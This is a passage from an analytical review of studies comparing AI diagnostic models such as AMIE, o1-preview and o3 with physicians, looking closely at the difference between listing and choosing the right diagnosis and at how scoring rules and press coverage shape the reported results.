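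The comprehensiveness scale ran from 1 to 4, where 4 meant the list included every reasonable candidate. AMIE's lists received a 4 in 55% of cases. Physicians' lists received a 4 significantly more often with AMIE than with search.

These ratings suggest that AMIE didn't get its coverage by adding irrelevant diseases. They aren't fully independent of coverage, however, because the specialists knew the correct diagnosis and probably found a list more appropriate just because it included that diagnosis. Only one specialist rated each case, so we can't tell how much another specialist would have disagreed.

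### What AMIE's list did for the physicians

Compared with no help, AMIE raised the physicians' coverage by 18 points and their top-1 accuracy by 9, while search raised them by 11 and 8. Physicians with AMIE listed the right diagnosis in about 22 more cases than physicians with search (about seven points), but ranked it first in only about three more (about one point).

On cases in internal medicine, the physicians' own specialty, both groups had a top-1 accuracy of 24.5%, although the AMIE group's coverage was five percentage points higher.

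The final scores somewhat understate AMIE's benefit, because the AMIE group started lower. With AMIE, physicians added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. With search, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. These changes and the final scores imply that, before getting any help, the AMIE group had listed the right diagnosis in about 31% of cases and the search group in 36%. AMIE therefore improved coverage by about 12 percentage points more than search did, although the final scores differ by only seven.

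The paper doesn't give each group's starting top-1 accuracy. If both groups began with a selection rate of 47%, AMIE's advantage over search in top-1 accuracy would be about three points instead of one, which is still small compared with 12 points. But the margin of error on the top-1 difference is about seven points either way, so the study can't rule out that AMIE helps physicians choose by a useful amount.

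Some of the extra coverage may also come from longer lists. Physicians averaged 6.4 diagnoses unaided, 6.9 with search and 7.6 with AMIE, and McDuff and colleagues don't report adjusting this comparison for list length. Physicians took a little over seven minutes to revise a list with either tool, so time doesn't explain the extra coverage.

A physician who had simply copied AMIE's own list would have done better on both measures than the physicians who worked with it. McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of them and offer three reasons for the shortfall:

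- Physicians stuck to the diagnoses they had already written down. The design may have made this worse by having them write a list just before they saw AMIE's.
- Their follow-up questions sometimes led AMIE toward diagnoses that the evidence didn't support.
- AMIE didn't make clear when it was unsure, so they found it hard to judge how far to trust it.

One physician also found that in complex cases AMIE tended to reason from isolated symptoms instead of the whole picture. Another, simpler reason may be that a diagnosis the physician hadn't thought of is likely to seem less convincing than those already on the list, and so to end up near the bottom.

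### Other trials of model assistance

Whether a model's list improves the physician's first choice seems to depend partly on what the physician would otherwise have used. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients with or without live suggestions from a GPT-4o-based tool. Doctors without the tool couldn't look anything up.

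The tool raised top-3 accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. Top-1 accuracy went from 47.8% to 57%, but that change was inconclusive (*P* = 0.08). A nine-point rise is also what AMIE achieved over no help, so the two studies agree better than they seem to. What AMIE didn't do was clearly beat search. (The company that makes the tool is among the affiliations of Cusacovich and colleagues.)

Beginners may gain much more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were right with a model and 32.4% without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model put the right diagnosis first and none of the others did. A model can help students by naming diseases they have barely heard of and so can't rank first on their own. Experienced internists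 have less to gain in this way.

The order of a model's list can also mislead. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases with scans. One group saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, ranked, with a short justification for each. The right diagnosis was on the list in 16 cases and first in 13. The radiologists who saw the list were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help (95% interval from 4 points worse to 9 points better).

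Another group saw a single diagnosis with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and was 12.2 points more accurate than the group with no help. Part of that advantage came from better advice, because the diagnosis GPT-4 reached this way was right in 16 cases. But the rate at which radiologists accepted wrong advice also differed between formats. They gave a wrong first entry on the ranked list as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound, compared with 25% to 31% for a wrong single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

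Those percentages come from only seven cases in which the first entry was wrong. Still, if readers rely this heavily on the top of a list, a right diagnosis in fourth place won't help them much, and a model's coverage will make it look more useful as an assistant than it is.

The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites 102,059 real online primary care visits in which clinicians saw a model's list of diagnoses before deciding. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and its first entry in 60.9%. The figures don't show whether clinicians followed the model or would have made the same diagnosis without it.

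### Consultations with patient actors

In the 302 published cases, someone else had already questioned the patient and written up the answers. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested a version of AMIE that did the questioning itself. *Nature* published this study in the same month as the one on the 302 cases.

Google trained this version partly on transcripts of real medical visits and partly on simulated ones. In the simulations, copies of AMIE played the patient, the doctor, and a critic who knew the diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. Before each reply to a patient, AMIE updated its differential diagnosis, noted what information was missing, drafted a response, and then checked and revised it.

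Actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. Each actor had two text-chat consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses, and three specialists judged whether it contained the right one.

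AMIE was more accurate than the physicians at every k from 1 to 10. It usually gave ten diagnoses, while the physicians averaged 5.36, so list length could explain some of its lead at k above 3. Every list had at least three entries, so length can't explain the lead at k = 1, 2 or 3.

The main scoring rule counted a "closely related" diagnosis as a match. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, AMIE also led at every k when only exact matches counted. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't list the percentages, so there is no exact selection rate to compare with the 49% from the published cases.

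AMIE could have outperformed the physicians by asking better questions or by making better use of the answers. To find out which, Tu and colleagues had AMIE list possible diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It did about as well as with its own consultations, and better than the physicians who had asked the questions. A language model scored these lists, but its scores had followed the same trends as the specialists'. AMIE's advantage therefore seems to lie in interpreting the history, which fits the results on the published cases, where everyone worked from the same write-up.

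The supplement includes a sample consultation about chest pain that had gone away on its own. AMIE's list starts with unstable angina and a heart attack and ends with a blood clot in the lung. It omits aortic dissection but includes, in fifth place, "atypical chest pain", which is closer to a description of the complaint than a diagnosis. This is only one example, but it shows that a ten-item list can leave out a diagnosis that would be dangerous to miss.

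The setting also put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they were used to seeing or at least hearing their patients and had only a couple of practice sessions with text chat. But AMIE's accuracy fell sharply with simulated patients who spoke poor English.

### Rare diseases and an old model

McDuff and colleagues are "very cautious" about what their results imply for AMIE as a standalone diagnostic tool. The NEJM cases are mostly rare diseases, while most patients have common ones. Doing well on these cases could even be a bad sign in a clinic if it results from suggesting rare diseases too readily to everyone. Neither study tests this properly. Nearly all of Tu's scenarios involved a disease, whereas much of primary care consists of establishing that nothing serious is wrong. Ten scenarios described patients with no worrying new diagnosis, such as one whose constipation had cleared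 up. AMIE seemed to keep its lead on those, but ten are too few to be sure.

AMIE is also an old model. Google built it on PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and the preprint of the consultation study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), came out more than a year before the *Nature* version. Google has since tested several successors. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes one that also reads images, and it again beat primary care physicians at every list length from top-1 to top-10. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes another that manages patients over several visits. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a later AMIE talked to real patients and listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases.

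General-purpose models have also improved. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran GPT-5 on 61 NEJM cases. It listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% to 82.5% of cases, depending on how much it reasoned before answering. With more than minimal reasoning, it ranked the right diagnosis first in about 58% of cases, nearly as often as AMIE had listed it anywhere. The cases and scoring differ, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

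AMIE's scores are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. The physicians' scores are much less outdated, and they show how often individual physicians rank the right diagnosis first once they have thought of it, information that *MEDSYN* lacks.

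## OpenAI's o1 models and physicians on published cases and emergency patients

OpenAI's o1-preview did better than AMIE both at listing the right diagnosis and at ranking it first. Released in September 2024, o1-preview was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 30, 2026) compared o1-preview with physicians in five experiments on written cases. A sixth experiment compared the full o1 model, released in December 2024, with two physicians on real emergency patients.

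News reports focused on the experiment with emergency patients. In it, o1 listed the right diagnosis more often than either physician, but the scoring ignored the order of the list, so the experiment is evidence only about listing the right diagnosis. The evidence about choosing it comes from the published cases.

### From 52% to 98% on one set of cases

o1-preview wrote a ranked list for each of 143 NEJM conference cases from 2021 to September 2024, and two internists scored the lists on the Bond scale. Its success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success:

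| What counts | Bond score | Cases | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first | not used | 143 | 52% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | 5 | 143 | 78.3% |
| Right or very close diagnosis on the list | 4 or 5 | 70 of the 143 | 88.6% |
| Anything closely related and possibly helpful | 3, 4 or 5 | 143 | 97.9% |

The last figure is 140 of the 143 lists. Only 112 lists contained the right diagnosis, so 28 got credit without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study*, the breast-imaging specialist Ignacio Miranda Gómez said that up to almost 98% of diagnoses were correct, counting near misses. His description is too generous, because a list can score 3 without containing anything a physician would call a near miss.

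A list can also get the full score of 5 without putting the right diagnosis first. The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* gives the example of a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, which GPT-4 had failed to list. o1-preview's list scored 5, but it put anthrax of the skin first and the right infection third.

Dividing 52% by 78.3% gives a selection rate of 66%, compared with 49% for AMIE.

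### Compared with GPT-4 and with physicians

An earlier GPT-4 study by Kanjee and colleagues used 70 of the same cases, and two of its three authors also worked on the o1 study. On those 70 cases, o1-preview's list scored higher than GPT-4's in 17 and lower in five. o1-preview listed the right diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of the cases, and GPT-4 did so in 72.9%.

GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 39% of the 70 cases, 13 points below o1-preview's result on all 143. Most of that gap comes from o1-preview's higher coverage. With GPT-4's selection rate of 60%, o1-preview would still have ranked the right diagnosis first in 47% of cases. The remaining five points come from its higher selection rate, but the margin of error on the difference in selection rates is about 17 percentage points either way, so we can't tell whether o1-preview chooses better than GPT-4.

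GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in 45 cases, at an average position of 2.5. It ranked the diagnosis first in 27 of these cases and, on average, close to fifth in the other 18.

Kanjee and colleagues chose the top diagnosis as their main outcome in advance and treated coverage as secondary, while the o1-preview study's main outcome was the quality of the whole list.

Memorized answers could have raised o1-preview's scores. Its coverage was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended in October 2023 and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But those percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the data are also compatible with a 20-point drop.

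Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with physicians on 101 cases that were also in the AMIE study, and report that the model had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd quotes the model's scores from the supplement as 66.3% top-1 and 81.2% top-10. On all 302 AMIE cases, even physicians with search reached only 24% and 45%. The 101 cases would have to be far easier than the rest for physicians to come close to o1-preview.

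The 66.3% is hard to reconcile with the 52% on the full set. If both came from the same lists and the same scoring, o1-preview would have ranked the right diagnosis first in 67 of these 101 cases but in only seven or eight of the other 42, despite listing it in about 30 of those. A difference in scoring seems the most likely explanation. The discrepancy affects the selection rate, which is 82% on the 101 cases and 66% on the full set.

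Even 66% is 19 points higher than the rate for unaided physicians in the AMIE study, and 12 points higher than for physicians with search. Chance could just about explain the second difference but probably not the first. This is the reverse of what *MEDSYN* found on cases from the same journal. The studies used different scorers, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, but it counts against the idea that models in general choose worse than physicians. One difference from *MEDSYN* is that o1-preview worked only from text, while the models in *MEDSYN* also had to read the images.

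A later OpenAI model, o3, did a little better still. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a larger set of 377 cases. It ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and in the top ten in 84%, a selection rate of 71%. GPT-4.1 scored the lists, and in a check it had agreed with physicians on 86% of them.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

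For the emergency experiment, the researchers randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period. All of them were admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample excludes patients who were sent home. The final analysis covers 76 of the 80.

Each reader wrote a differential diagnosis at three moments, using text taken directly from the patient's record:

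- **Triage:** the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis.
- **First physician contact:** the emergency physician's history, examination and written reasoning, with laboratory results and imaging reports.
- **Admission:** the history and examination by the team taking over, with their assessment and plan.

The readers were o1, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model without o1's extended reasoning) and two attending internists (fully trained specialists in internal medicine). Two other attending internists had already read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on a reference diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing which reader had written each one.

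Physicians and models format their lists differently, so software first converted every list to the same style, spelled out abbreviations and kept only the top five diagnoses. This seems to have hidden where most lists came from. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one rater answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

These are the shares of lists that scored 4 or 5, so they count very close diagnoses as well as exact ones:

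| Reader | Triage | First physician contact | Admission | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% | 14.5 points |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% | 23.6 points |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% | 19.7 points |

At triage, o1 covered the diagnosis in 51 patients, while the two physicians did so in 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over Physician 1 had narrowed to two patients. Some of the differences were statistically significant at the first two time points, but none were later.

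The raters initially gave the same score to just 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Many of those disagreements may not have affected the result, since scores of 4 and 5 both count as a success here, but a different pair of raters could easily have changed a two-patient lead.

A more basic problem is that the later notes contain other physicians' opinions. From the second moment on, readers could see what the emergency physician thought was wrong, and at admission they could also see the new team's assessment. Some of the diagnoses on their lists may have come from those notes. This doesn't obviously favor o1 or the physicians, but it makes 81.6% a poor estimate of how well o1 would do with the findings alone. The triage scores are less affected, although the nurse's presumptive diagnosis may have helped there too.

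### Listing reported as diagnosing

None of these percentages measures how often a reader ranked the right diagnosis first, a point that news coverage mostly ignored. The headlines of Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) go beyond what the experiment measured. The otherwise careful allenlimd wrongly describes o1's 67.1% at triage as the share of patients for whom it ranked the right diagnosis first.

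At triage, o1 would have ranked the right diagnosis first more often than Physician 1 as long as its selection rate was more than about 82% of that physician's (55.3/67.1). At admission, the cutoff is about 97%, so a slightly lower selection rate than the physician's would have put o1 behind. Because the lists were already ranked, scoring the first entry on each would show who put the right diagnosis first more often.

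The comparison also relies on two physicians. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* objects that neither was an emergency physician and that listing likely diagnoses isn't really what emergency physicians do. The first objection is fair, although internists are reasonable comparators for patients on their way to a medical ward. Brodeur and colleagues largely concede the second, writing that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. They call their experiment a proof of concept.

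Several experts made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, who studies AI at the University of Surrey, thought the study was excellent but the press release was too optimistic in claiming that the model beat doctors in "emergency room decisions". Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, thought the model was a promising source of second opinions but wanted evidence that better lists of diagnoses lead to better care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study doesn't show which patients the model misdiagnoses. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients, for example, and the average wouldn't show this.

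The experiment also used only text. o1 received reports of scans, not the images, and neither it nor the two physicians could see or question the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at combining information a physician has already gathered. He said they are not good at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, calling colleagues and following up leads. He described the result as evidence that the models' diagnostic performance on written cases holds up with real clinical data.

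### Why the physicians gained more

The physicians gained 20 to 24 points between triage and admission, while o1 gained 14.5. This suggests to allenlimd that the model's advantage lies in situations with little information. Brodeur told DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that the scores converge with more information. Physicians may make better use of new evidence, but o1 also started higher and had fewer missed diagnoses left to find, so it might have gained less even if it used the evidence equally well.

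One way to allow for the different starting points is to look at how far each reader reduced its misses:

| Reader | Missed at triage | Missed at admission | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 25 | 14 | 44% |
| Physician 1 | 34 | 16 | 53% |
| Physician 2 | 38 | 23 | 39% |

On this measure, o1 falls between the two physicians. The comparison probably puts o1 at a slight disadvantage, because the patients it missed at triage were likely harder to diagnose, on average, than those the physicians missed. Some of o1's misses may also have been impossible to diagnose by admission, since the reference diagnosis drew on follow-up visits. o1 looks slightly worse when odds are compared instead. Its odds of covering the diagnosis rose 2.2-fold, compared with 2.3-fold for Physician 2 and threefold for Physician 1.

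The difference in starting point therefore explains most or all of the difference between o1 and Physician 2. Physician 1 may have made better use of the later notes, but that physician's net gain was only seven patients larger than o1's. There is also some evidence that a reasoning model gains more when it starts lower. When Buckley and colleagues revealed NEJM cases in stages, o3's coverage rose by 29 percentage points from 27%.

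The treating physicians' notes may also explain why the gap narrowed. A reader who hadn't thought of a diagnosis at triage could recognize it later in someone else's assessment, and the physicians had missed more diagnoses at triage than the model had. This would narrow the gap even if nobody weighed the evidence better. In any case, these are gains in listing the right diagnosis, and gains in choosing it could look quite different.

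### Where o1-preview did not clearly improve

The preprint described "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The *Science* version dropped that word from its title and reports that o1-preview didn't always clearly improve on earlier models.

Using only the triage information from 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents (physicians still in specialist training). In about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview left out more than a third of these diagnoses. Eighteen cases are too few to show that the models and physicians performed equally well, but the result gives no reason to think that o1-preview's broader lists make it safer.

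Another experiment used six cases adapted from a 1994 study by Berner and colleagues. The cases have never been public, so o1-preview is unlikely to have seen them in training. The score combined possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for physicians using conventional resources. o1-preview's estimated lead over those physicians was 20 points, but the 95% interval ran from just below zero to 41.

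The model's largest lead came on five cases about managing patients, where it scored 89% and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. allenlimd argues that the scoring rewarded long answers. One question, on investigating a patient's weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items, with no penalty for unnecessary tests.

The same problem affects the experiment on choosing the next test for NEJM cases, where o1-preview's plan was right in 87.5% of 136 cases. In one case of Crohn's disease, it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the raters still judged the plan helpful. But for another patient, it suggested 20 tests and left out the one that mattered, a blood ammonia level.

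allenlimd thinks the same bias explains the pattern across all six experiments, with large leads where the scoring rewards long lists and small ones where it requires judgment. The cannot-miss result doesn't fit. It rewards listing as directly as any score in the study, and o1-preview had no clear lead there. o1-preview also got perfect marks on 78 of 80 write-ups scored for how well they presented the reasoning, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The bias is real, but it isn't the whole explanation.

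The experiment on probabilities comes closest to testing the weighing of evidence. Earlier research had asked 553 clinicians to estimate the chance that a patient had a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Experts had derived reference ranges from published studies. These are the median estimates after a positive result, from the preprint:

| Suspected condition | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
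|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

o1-preview was much better than GPT-4 on the heart case and only modestly better overall. Both models were far better than clinicians on breast cancer. On pneumonia and urinary tract infection, o1-preview made the same error as everyone else and treated a positive result as near proof. A model that overrates a positive test in this way could list the right diagnosis and still rank the wrong one above it.

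## PrIME-LLM: a study that found the opposite

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 13, 2026) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on 29 textbook cases. The models were weakest at differential diagnosis and strongest at final diagnosis. This is the reverse of the studies so far, in which models have been better at listing the right diagnosis than at choosing it.

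*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reports that the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The two figures probably come from different scoring rules, one with partial credit and one without. Scoring also explains much of the conflict with the earlier studies, because Rao and colleagues required a complete and exact list, whereas the others required only that the right diagnosis appear somewhere on the list.

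### Twenty-nine cases in stages

The cases are online teaching exercises from the MSD Manual, a medical reference known in the United States as the Merck Manual. The test-taker reads the patient's history and examination, lists a differential, and chooses which tests to order. After seeing the results, the test-taker gives the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each case also includes miscellaneous questions about related medical knowledge.

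In Merck Manuals' *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man*, a case in the same series, the reader answers the differential question by selecting every listed condition that the history and examination cannot exclude. Sepsis is a wrong answer because, although it can cause low blood pressure and a fast pulse, this man's illness has come on slowly and he has no fever. The differential question in Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* has almost the same wording.

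Each model worked through each case three times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The 16,254 responses cover only 29 patients and work out at 258 questions per run, or about nine per case. Nine medical students scored the responses, one student to each response, by matching what the model wrote to the options in the manual's answer key.

A model that failed a question still received the correct information for the next stage, so a poor differential didn't keep it from getting the test results it needed later, though it could in a hospital. Marc Succi, the study's senior author, says in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* that the model has to form its own differential and order its own tests. That description is generous, because the results arrived whatever the model ordered. If the prompts matched the manual exactly, as the paper states,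 the model also had a list of conditions to pick from.

### Accuracy and failure rate

The paper reports accuracy and a failure rate. The failure rate is the share of questions on which a model missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. Accuracy is the average proportion correct, and it must include partial credit, since otherwise a failure rate above 80% would mean an accuracy below 20%.

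| Area | Accuracy compared with diagnostic testing | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 8 points lower | Above 80% |
| Diagnostic testing | – | In between |
| Management | 5 points higher | In between |
| Miscellaneous | 8 points higher | In between |
| Final diagnosis | 13 points higher | Below 40% |

The middle column comes from a regression across all the models, not from their actual accuracy levels. Peter Attia MD, a physician's newsletter, reports accuracy of about 75% on differential diagnosis and 85–95% on final diagnosis and management. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that the best models failed 9% of final-diagnosis questions, while some models failed every differential question in certain scenarios.

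If some models failed nearly 40% of the final-diagnosis questions, the models can't all have been fully right on more than 90% of them. The hospital's 90% is probably accuracy with partial credit. Suppose a question has one right option and four wrong ones, and a model gets credit for each option it judges correctly. A model that picks a wrong option still correctly rejects the other three, so it scores three out of five, or 60%, for a wrong diagnosis. Failure rates of 9% to 40% would become accuracies of 96% to 84%, which is close to the range in the newsletter.

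The hospital's comparison therefore seems to put a lenient score for final diagnosis next to a strict one for differential diagnosis. The two areas are 21 points apart when both are scored by accuracy, and at least 40 points apart when both are scored by failure rate. Differential diagnosis comes last either way, so the strict rule didn't create the pattern, but it made the gap look much larger.

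Press coverage then lost the distinction altogether. OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reported that chatbots gave incorrect diagnoses in over 80% of cases when information was incomplete. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they "got it wrong 80% of the time". Succi more carefully described the 80% as failure to get the full list in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*.

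### How a mostly right list fails

Suppose a question offers eight conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If those judgments are independent, the chance of getting all eight right is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

The model fails 83% of the questions, even though four out of five of its judgments are correct. At the 75% accuracy in the newsletter, a model would fail 82% of questions with only six options. To pass half of the eight-option questions, a model would need about 92% accuracy on each option.

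Real mistakes aren't independent. If a model's errors cluster in a few hard cases, more of its other answers will be fully right, and its failure rate will be lower than the calculated one. But the arithmetic shows that a model can have a failure rate above 80% even when its lists are mostly correct.

The rule also penalizes caution. A reader who keeps sepsis on the 29-year-old's list because it would be dangerous to miss gets no credit for the question. A reader who names only one disease also gets no credit.

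*SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy benchmark, also uses all-or-nothing scoring but criticizes it for treating a partly correct answer the same as a completely wrong one. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found no common method for scoring select-all questions, and some schools gave partial credit. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* still gives a 2 on its five-point scale to a differential that includes a relevant diagnosis but omits an important alternative.

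There is a case for strictness, though. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Succi worries about a stroke patient who waits an extra hour while a model works through diagnoses that should never have been on the list. Coverage doesn't measure that delay at all. The manual's question is also closer to what a physician has to decide at that point, namely which conditions the evidence so far leaves open. The question is a good one, but a pass-or-fail score discards most of the information in the answer.

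### The area of a pentagon

Rao and colleagues also combine the five accuracies into one number, the PrIME-LLM score (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs). They mark each accuracy on one of five spokes, join the marks, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area a perfect model would get. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowest, at 0.64. (One passage in the paper puts Claude 3.5 Haiku last instead.)

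The shape is made of five triangles, and the area of each is proportional to the product of two neighboring accuracies. If the accuracies are *a*₁ to *a*₅ in order around the plot, then

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁)/5.

A weak area therefore shrinks two triangles. A model with 100% in four areas and 0% in the fifth loses two triangles and scores 0.60. A model with 80% in every area has the same average but scores 0.64. Rao and colleagues chose the measure because a plain average can hide a serious weakness.

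But four points is a small penalty for a model that is useless in one area. The penalty also depends on which areas are neighbors:

| Accuracies, in order around the plot | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 50%, 100%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 50%, 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 0.65 |

The uneven model scores higher than the even one when its two weak areas are next to each other. This matters because differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, the models' two weakest areas, are next to each other in the paper's order.

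A model that averages 85% across the five areas and is as uneven as the regression suggests, with about 73% on differential diagnosis and 94% on final diagnosis, would score 0.72. A model with 85% in every area would get the same score. The newsletter is therefore wrong that differential diagnosis lowered the composite scores significantly more than an average would show.

The scores are lower and more spread out than the accuracies mainly because the formula multiplies accuracies. If a model is equally accurate in every area, its score is its accuracy squared. The models' overall accuracies ran from 81% to 90%, and squaring those gives 0.66 to 0.81, a range about as wide as that of the actual scores. The two measures also rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). The PrIME-LLM score therefore adds little to the comparison between listing and choosing, and the separate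 results by area are much more useful for it.

### One model, both patterns

The same model can produce both results, which is the clearest sign that the tests explain much of the disagreement. In *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier set of 36 MSD cases to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and awarded a point for each correct decision. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* gave 40 NEJM conference cases from 2022 to GPT-3.5, asked it for a differential, and then had it narrow the list to the most likely diagnosis.

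| Cases given to GPT-3.5 | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 36 MSD cases | 60.3% of decisions right | 76.9% right |
| 40 NEJM cases | Right diagnosis listed in 42.5% | Right diagnosis chosen in 27.5% |

GPT-3.5 looks better at choosing in the first row and better at listing in the second. Newer models show the same reversal. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the 21 models in the 2026 study, and in *MEDSYN* both listed diagnoses better than they chose them.

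One reason is that a model choosing from its own list can only pick the right diagnosis if it listed it. On the NEJM cases, GPT-3.5 listed the right diagnosis in 17 cases and then dropped it in six of them. The MSD questions don't have this limit, so a model can leave two conditions off the differential, fail that question, and still name the right disease later.

The model also has much more information when it answers the final question. On the MSD cases, it writes its differential from the history and examination alone, then gives its final diagnosis after seeing the test results. In *MEDSYN*, by contrast, both tasks used the same evidence. In 2023, Rao and colleagues attributed GPT-3.5's 16.6-point improvement to the additional clinical information. The two internists in the study of emergency patients also did much better once they had more of the record, which does not mean that physicians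 are poor at listing diagnoses.

The cases also differ in difficulty, since the MSD cases are standard presentations and the NEJM cases are puzzles. GPT-3.5's final diagnosis was right about 77% of the time on the MSD cases and 28% on the NEJM cases. Choosing a diagnosis is harder when several rare diseases fit the same findings than when the tests point to a textbook disease.

The researchers could put the 2026 study on the same scale as the others by checking whether each differential answer included the patient's eventual diagnosis. Models that get about three-quarters of their judgments right probably included it far more than 20% of the time, because the eventual diagnosis in a teaching case is usually one of the better-supported options.

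The two findings are therefore compatible. A model can be good at listing the right diagnosis but unreliable at deciding exactly which other conditions belong on the list. It can also be good at naming a textbook disease once test results are available, but choose badly among close alternatives in a difficult case.

### Do models settle on an answer too early?

Rao and colleagues interpret their result as premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis before the evidence justifies it. They argue that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, whereas models commit to a single answer. They also say that benchmarks which reward only the final diagnosis may encourage this. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts this interpretation and calls the study the clearest empirical argument for scoring each step of a model's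 reasoning.

The failure rate can't show this, because it counts missing diagnoses and extra ones alike. On an eight-option question, a model that leaves out two correct conditions and a model that adds two incorrect ones both get 75% of the judgments right, and both fail. Only the first has narrowed its list too early. Counting the two kinds of error separately would be a simple way to test the explanation.

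Omissions are probably common, but they may not be specific to diagnosis. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) tested models on select-all questions from six datasets, including one on news events, and found that nearly all the models chose too few answers. The shortfall grew with the number of correct options, and even the best model chose the right number of answers on only 48% of the questions. The same tendency may explain why models omit diagnoses, regardless of how they handle clinical uncertainty.

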